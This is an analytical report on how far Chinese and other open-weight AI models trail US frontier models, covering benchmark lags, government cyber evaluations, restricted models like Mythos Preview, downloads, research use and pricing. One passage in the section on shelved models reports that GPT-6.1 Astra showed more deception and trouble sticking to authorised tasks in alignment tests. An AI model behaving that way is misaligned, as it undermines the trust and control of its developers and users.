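Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at the time, but rated its overall capability as equal to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On PortBench, a held-out software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. V4, an older Chinese model, had scored 43.8%, so GLM-5.2 was no better on this test, though it was slightly ahead of V4 on most of the public software tests.

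The six-month gap is smaller than V4's eight months, but at least some of the improvement may come from a change in the tests. The new set left out abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4's weak points.

Careful testing also takes time, so its results can come out after attention has moved to a newer model. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and that week's headlines were about K3's results on Arena.

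### Can a government test be trusted?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Near the top of its press release on CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that the tasks are fair and that its software marks them correctly.

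That second worry applies to all private tests, and even public ones can be poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently reviewed a batch of benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge another four because they came with too little information.

CAISI took several steps that make deliberate bias less likely. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw V4's results, so it could not have dropped tests because V4 did well on them. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommended and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks and used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores on those tests were 5–10% lower without the prompt. Most of the tests are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat them.

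Choosing benchmarks in advance does not guarantee a fair comparison, since a Chinese tester could commit to a different nine and perhaps find a smaller gap. Token limits are another possible source of unfairness. CAISI gave each model about a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, using a formula that counts output most heavily, so a model that reasons at great length could run out before one that reasons briefly. There is no sign that this happened to V4, but Chinese models have often needed more tokens than rival models.

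The best reason to believe the eight-month estimate is that Epoch's capability index, which comes from outside government, gives V4 a similar lag.

### Public and private benchmarks compared

The analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned at the start, nine public and eight private, tried to measure how much difference it makes to keep the questions secret. For each benchmark, the analysts set score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open-weight model to reach it.

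Before Kimi K3 came out, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag had been shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since. From July 2024 onwards, the results for Chinese open-weight models alone were nearly the same as those for all open-weight models.

This is the most direct evidence that public tests flatter open-weight models, but several things may have exaggerated the difference:

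- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private. Open-weight models may simply be weaker at reasoning, whether or not the questions are secret.
- Testers with private questions often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and rent the models from other hosting companies, which sometimes run them slightly worse.
- Several of the "private" tests had leaked a little, mostly towards American labs. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and labs with closed models can see ARC-AGI questions when a tester submits them.
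- Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made most of the decisions about which data points to count. The analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include more.

CAISI ran the open-weight models itself and still found a large deficit on PortBench, so poor hosting cannot be the whole explanation. The analysts speculated that the gap is even wider in real work, because closed labs learn more from paying business customers.

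Mathematics results depend on how difficult the questions are. In CAISI's tests, V4 was almost level with GPT-5.5 on school competition problems. On FrontierMath, a far harder test that Epoch AI runs itself, scaling01 found Kimi K3 behind even the older GPT-5.2 Pro. That comparison is the one most exposed to the leak, because GPT-5.2 Pro is an OpenAI model, and the scores don't show how much the access helped.

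Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes a test that few labs are likely to have trained for. Models answered questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026.

### Cybersecurity

Governments are concerned about AI hacking, so they have tested it in detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a "cyber range", a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a long series of steps without help.

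Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity differ by model and by type of test:

| Tester | Open-weight models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
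| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, based on its 2026 results. That estimate excludes V4's results on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A model may also stall on a long task because it loses track of its plan rather than because it lacks the skill for the next step.

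CAISI and the UK institute got nearly the same result for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Both found it level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. They used largely different tests, so their agreement makes the result more credible.

The UK figures are also the best evidence that Chinese labs gained ground in the first half of 2026. In the 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, the lag had been growing. Both can be right, since the UK figures cover only cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave an earlier and broader estimate that open models were four to eight months behind, but it relied on other organisations' data.

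AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them, so the real lag may be a little shorter than these tests suggest. But the lag could also lengthen. GLM-5.2 and V4 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. Matching a February model in June is therefore weak evidence of how long it will take to match an April one.

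Z.ai also made the next leading open-weight model in this field, GLM-5.3. CAISI tested it in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published on 16 October. The UK's figure of four months for GLM-5.2 came from different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap widened.

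### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Five days after Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to a matter of weeks, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model jointly and rated it "significantly below" the newest American models and above GLM-5.2.

On ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, while the top American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

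The gap in those scores is wide partly because American models had improved very quickly. In CAISI's tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment earlier that month, GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 had scored 38.1%. GPT-5.5 was less than three months old when Moonshot announced K3. K3 scored less than half as much as the newest American models, but only about 6 to 9 points below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had been near the top in the spring. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by about 3 points between the two sets of tests.

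On UK AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the most reliable American models did so in six or seven. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish, in April. K3 was about three months behind if a single success counts as catching up, but it had not matched the most reliable American models' completion rate.

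In their joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. The two institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers would get less help from those models with such tasks, so the results show the gap between the labs' technology rather than between the products they sell.

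AISI had planned to repeat its full set of cyber tests on K3 once Moonshot published the weights, but the joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still covers only the smaller selection. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an evaluation of K3's general capability or any test of K3.1 Pro. The most favourable scores for Chinese models that autumn therefore came from Moonshot and the commercial leaderboards, with no official results on unpublished questions to compare them with.

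Cyber tests would not be a good way to fill that gap in the evidence. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported, so a low score could reflect that decision as much as the company's distance from the frontier. The frontier has also advanced since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had ranked above K3 in July, never broke into that network.

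## How unreleased American models change the measured gap

Nearly all published lag figures measure the time between public releases. Epoch AI, for example, used release dates to calculate its seven-month average lag for Chinese models. Analysts have little choice, because labs seldom disclose when they finished a model.

Release dates give the right answer if every lab waits equally long between having a model and releasing it. Otherwise the figure needs a correction:

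lag between labs = lag between releases + American waiting time − Chinese waiting time

Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model two months after an American lab releases an equally capable one. If the American lab had used its model privately for four months before release and the Chinese lab had done so for one, the actual gap was five months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which outsiders know how long a developer had a model before making it public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026. The model became publicly known in March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

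Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

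Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a release. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a newer restricted model that was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

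Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The time between the American model and the Chinese one depends on which date counts as its arrival:

| Starting date | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Days until Kimi K3 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 142 | 4.7 |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations | 100 | 3.3 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 44 | 1.4 |
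| 9 June | The public | 37 | 1.2 |

These intervals are better read as minimums for K3's lag. They would equal the lag only if K3 had matched the Mythos class, and Moonshot AI wrote at the launch that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5.

### How much the choice of date matters

Whether to count unreleased models matters most for the claims that the gap had shrunk to weeks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3's shortest lag was 37 days, measured from Fable 5's release. Mythos Preview would probably have outscored K3 too, given how close it was to its successor. Counting it would have lengthened K3's lag to 100 days, or to 142 if measured from the date Anthropic's staff got it.

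On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the same choice hardly matters. K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI is measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so scaling01 found that including Mythos Preview from 7 April made no difference. Including it from 24 February instead adds nine days and raises the lag from 4.4 months to 4.7. The two indexes would disagree much less if both counted restricted models.

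The restriction may also have hidden less of the gap than the nine weeks between April and June suggest. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161. Epoch AI's September data puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. If scaling01's estimate is right, the public soon had a model of similar general capability from a different company.

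That estimate is uncertain, however. Epoch tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, but its September data contain no score for it. Anthropic published a score on its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. As Anthropic warns, too few of these overlap with Epoch's for the two scales to be directly comparable. Most were also too easy to measure such a strong model precisely. scaling01 converted the score to Epoch's scale and got a 90% interval of 158 to 166. GPT-5.4 Pro had already matched the low end of that range in March, but no public model had reached the high end by September.

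### Public models with some abilities held back

A lab can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, although the same weights score far higher without the safeguards. As a result, the cybersecurity capability that Anthropic offers the public barely improved on 9 June.

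Moonshot's launch material labels its Fable 5 results "with fallback", meaning that Opus 4.8 may have supplied some of the answers. Moonshot does not say how often this happened. One of K3's best results was in writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, where Moonshot found it competitive with Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards also cover some work on building frontier AI, including training infrastructure and chip design. If kernel tasks triggered those safeguards, K3 was partly competing with Opus 4.8, an older model.

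Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next models. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on the version for general use.

### When a Chinese model might match Mythos Preview

To estimate a forward-looking lag, an analyst has to forecast the follower's progress:

time still needed = (target score − follower's score) ÷ follower's points gained per year

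In July 2026 scaling01 extended the Chinese trend lines on ECI until they reached 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score. The lags below count from 7 April:

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% range | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 months |
| Moonshot alone | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |
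| Z.ai alone | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |

Counting from 24 February would add 1.4 months to each lag without changing the forecast dates. scaling01 preferred the April date because staff may not have had the same version in February, and because nobody outside the labs knows when other models were first available internally.

The central dates cannot all be right, because if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China has reached it by then too, not the following March. The dates differ because each line follows a different set of models. The ranges are also too narrow, since scaling01 treated the target of 161 as exact. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so each point of error in the target moves Moonshot's projected date by almost four weeks.

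The forecast did not depend on K3 being a breakthrough, since its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, as *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* pointed out. Epoch AI's September score for K3 was 1.8 points higher, which alone would bring Moonshot's date forward by nearly seven weeks. But Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5, as Epoch refitted the index. If Mythos Preview's score rose by the same 2.5 points, K3 was about 6.2 points behind it rather than 5.5, and Moonshot's date would be two or three weeks later.

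No Chinese model in Epoch's data through mid-August had reached 161, and even the top of K3's margin of error was below that. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too late to be included.

When K3.1 Pro launched in October, however, it outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, as Willison noted. Fable 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described it in September as part of its most capable model yet. On that mix of tests, a Chinese model had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview within about six and a half months of 7 April, two months before the earliest of scaling01's central dates. This neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because the forecast was for ECI, on which K3 had been much further behind. As of early December, all three central dates were still to come, and American labs had already released stronger models than Mythos Preview.

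### Shelved and restricted models in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to the model's results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble sticking to authorised tasks. It is debatable whether such a model belongs to the frontier, since OpenAI had built it but judged it unfit to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, about seven weeks after the report, so the delay to the public frontier was fairly short.

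Google took a different course with Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis was able to test the model and ranked it first, although the public could not use it. Readers who assume that a leaderboard covers only models they can use will misread the gap, in this case for the 12 days until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

scaling01 thought that holding back had created much of the apparent catch-up in July. In this account, Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were delaying them, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous capabilities. Had both been public, nobody would have said that K3 had caught up.

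Later scores give some support to the idea that unreleased American models made the real gap larger than the measured one in July. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 44 points and both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, a gap of nine points compared with the three reported in July headlines. Some of the difference may come from changes to the tests. The claim that the American models were ready in July is also a guess, and Fable 5.1 came out 47 days after K3, long enough for a good deal of further training.

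### Chinese labs have unreleased models too

Chinese labs also use their models before they release them. Moonshot AI wrote that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in the model's development. It gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell how much to subtract from the 142 days between Mythos Preview's internal debut and K3's launch. If Moonshot's staff had a usable K3 a month before its launch, the gap between the two models' internal debuts would be about 112 days.

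People tend to fill in the missing number with an assumption. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months by comparing Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Another put the true gap at about six months, replying that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and that Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Chinese labs may well release faster, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing alone could delay American models by an extra month. But "a couple of weeks" is a guess, and using an internal date for the American model and a public date for the Chinese one will always make the gap look longer.

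It is also fair to ask why a model that nobody can buy should count. A reader commenting on scaling01's article argues that companies pay for work done at an acceptable price and quality, not for intelligence in the abstract. If so, K3 would not need to close the last four to six months of the gap to take business from American labs. This is a convincing argument about markets, and a government without access to Mythos is in much the same position as those companies.

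While Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. Anthropic's staff also used it in their research and estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, because experiments also need computing power. Even a much smaller effect would help a lab build its next model, and rivals would not see that benefit in public scores.

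### Which frontier fits which question

The best publicly available models are the right ones to compare for a company choosing a model, or for an investor asking whether American labs can keep charging more than Chinese ones. Restricted models matter to them mainly as a hint of what will go on sale in a few months. For tasks that trigger safeguards, they should also compare the models as sold, with safeguards on.

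Judging what a country's labs can build requires comparing their best models, including unreleased ones. This comparison matters for whether export controls are working, which country is likely to lead next year, and what an intelligence agency with privileged access might be able to do. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the labs themselves, so the gap should be given as a range. For K3 in July, counting Mythos Preview from February gives a gap of at least 4.7 months, minus however long Moonshot had K3 in private.

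People who defend computer networks need both. Their head start began when they got Mythos Preview, in April or a few weeks earlier, and ends when attackers can get an equally good hacking model that lacks effective safeguards. The first such model could be an open-weight Chinese one. scaling01's dates suggest a head start of roughly 9 to 11 months, but they come from an index of general capability, and Chinese models have tended to be weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding.

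## Whether China leads in open-weight models

The claim that Chinese labs lead in open-weight models is stronger than the claim that they have reached the frontier, because the best American models are closed and so are excluded from an open-weight comparison. How strong it is depends on whether "lead" refers to what the models can do, how many people use them or how much they cost.

### Capability

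In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's V3 overtook it that December. V3 scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite scale for that period, compared with 86 for Llama and 95.5 for the closed GPT-4o. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the best open model from each region on Arena and the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese models passed American ones on both measures in late 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in between, did not change the order.

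Nvidia narrowed China's lead in open-weight models in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave Nvidia's new model 47.7 points and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 53.9. The previous best American open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had 39.2, so the Chinese lead fell from about 15 points to about 6. The larger gpt-oss model, by then ten months old, scored 33.3.

Meta had meanwhile turned to closed models, but on 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not claim that the model leads the world. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. It has 1.1 trillion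 parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

At the launch Amazon (2026) published a comparison on 12 tests, including three built from work in its own businesses, whose data it keeps out of training. These are eight of the 12, with scores in percent or points out of 100:

| Test | Questions | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Muse Spark Open | Best closed model |
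|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (software tasks) | Held out | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Held out | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 72.6 |
| Code Quality | Held out | 32.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 8.3 | 51.6 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 11.1 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 65.2 |
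| Terminal-Bench Science | Public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | Public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 76.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests but lost to it on all three held-out tests. Moonshot AI may have tuned its model to public tests, but Amazon also had an advantage on the held-out ones, since its engineers know what work in its businesses looks like even if they never trained Ergo on those tasks. Amazon does not seem to have handicapped K3.1 Pro, whose scores on the two versions of Terminal-Bench were within three points of those Moonshot reported.

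China therefore still led in capability in early December 2026, but its lead depended heavily on Moonshot. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on nearly every test, while GLM-5.3 beat Muse Spark Open on all the tests. In Raschka's count for early December, Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro.

Which open model is best for a user also depends on their hardware. Few organisations can run the top model, K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, whereas Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. Chinese labs also make strong small models. Willison (2026) noted that in August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, which is about 28 times its size.

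### Downloads

Lambert and Brand measured adoption mainly by downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the region where its developer is headquartered. They found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million.

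Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads, 82% of the total for Chinese models, and Llama had 476 million. Without Qwen, China would have had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Qwen's lead comes largely from small models. About three-quarters of downloads in the study were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads. Moonshot, whose models prompted most of the parity headlines in 2026, contributed little to China's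 download lead.

American models still dominate one size class. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, while the runner-up, from the French company Mistral, had 6.1 million. Because small and old models collect more downloads, Lambert and Brand also devised a measure that allows for size and age:

relative adoption = a model's downloads so many days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

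gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the monitoring period, although DeepSeek was the most popular maker of very large models.

### What a download count shows

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Software developers often run automated tests that download a small model each time. A test that runs 100 times a day would add 36,500 downloads a year without anyone reading the model's output. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one download. The count therefore exaggerates the use of small models, which are Qwen's speciality, and misses much of the commercial use of large ones. It also excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, so it could be missing some Chinese use in particular.

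Download totals are better evidence of what developers experiment with than of what the public uses. But Chinese models also lead in the number of new models that people make by adapting existing ones, which takes more commitment than downloading them. Lambert and Brand found that adaptations of Chinese models rose from 10% of the total in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

Another measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. By August, according to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models of any kind were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But this traffic excludes ChatGPT use and direct purchases from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about the whole AI market. Users on OpenRouter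 also switch quickly. Meta's share among open models fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025, and a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% within about a month of its release.

### Which models scientists use

Research papers give a different view of adoption, because authors normally name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in the research itself. A trained classifier separated use from mere mention, with about 89% accuracy. Dunivin then split the papers into those that used one family of models, where the authors had probably picked a tool, and those that used several, often to compare them. In 2026 the shares were:

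| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family, but much of this came from researchers in China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the latter group, 18.5% used an open-weight model from elsewhere, twice the share that used a Chinese one. The estimates are less certain for the newest papers because Dunivin could identify a country for only 39.5% of the single-family papers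 that used Qwen in 2026.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found instead that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. However, they counted references to models, and a researcher may well cite Qwen or use it as a baseline without choosing it as a main tool. Dunivin's figures are therefore the better guide to preference. Jin and colleagues also found hardly any mentions of Chinese models in American patents, although researchers at American companies refer to them in papers. They suspect that companies use the models but avoid naming them in legal documents. If so, patents understate commercial adoption.

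### Price

Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap, but their list prices overlap with American ones. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Those for Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 date from October 2026 and the rest from spring, and Willison and CAISI recorded most of them:

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chinese | 0.14 | 0.28 |
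| GPT-5.4 nano | American | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | American | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | American | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | American | 4.00 | 20.00 |

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also compared cost per task. It looked for an American model that was not much worse than V4 on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. GPT-5.4 mini's combined capability score was 749, close to V4's 800. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on average on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

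The list prices help explain the mixed result. V4 charges more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for input but about a quarter less for output. If both models used the same number of tokens, V4 would be cheaper roughly when the output was longer than the input. V4 also charges a fifth as much for repeated input, which matters in long tasks where a model rereads its earlier work.

CAISI's comparison shows that the Chinese model has a modest price advantage over a small American model of similar ability. It doesn't support the common impression that Chinese models do the same work for a tiny fraction of the price. That impression usually comes from comparing them with the most expensive American models, which can do more.

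Even the modest cost advantage may not have lasted. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, the first such rise for an open model. If the smaller increase applied to V4 Pro, it would cost about $8 per million output tokens, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. American open models have also become competitive. On Amazon's held-out software test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and K3.1 Pro cost $1.58.

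Open weights protect customers from price increases, which a low list price cannot do. If DeepSeek raises its price, another company with suitable hardware can offer the same model for less, whereas only OpenAI and its partners can offer GPT-5.4 mini.

### Why Chinese labs publish weights

Free distribution is a quick way for a lab to become known when it is trying to win customers from OpenAI or Google. Foreign companies that would not send their data to a Chinese service can run a Chinese model on their own machines. Dunivin describes open release as an industrial strategy that attracts developers, helps set standards and weakens established companies that sell access. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that Chinese labs need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money, and open releases with high scores serve that purpose.

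The Chinese government encourages the practice. In policy documents, Jin and colleagues found three recurring aims: a larger developer community, common technical standards and less dependence on foreign technology. They also found that Chinese developers increased their copying of open AI code repositories much more than American developers did around major American policy events, especially new export controls. The timing is consistent with restrictions making open models more attractive in China, and a shortage of computing power may add to the motive, but other developments in Chinese AI at the time could also explain the increase.

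OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by selling access to their best models, and publishing the weights would let any hosting company undercut them. They would also lose control over misuse, because users can strip safeguards from downloaded weights and nobody can recall the files. Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who made the first prominent parity claim about DeepSeek and now speaks for Meta on AI, cited security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Chinese labs face the misuse problem too. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

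Some Chinese labs became less open in 2026. Alibaba and Z.ai kept some of their models closed, and Moonshot tightened its licence. Moonshot had released K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, with the extra condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). With K3, it began requiring larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. This protects Moonshot from competitors who would otherwise sell its model without having paid to train it.

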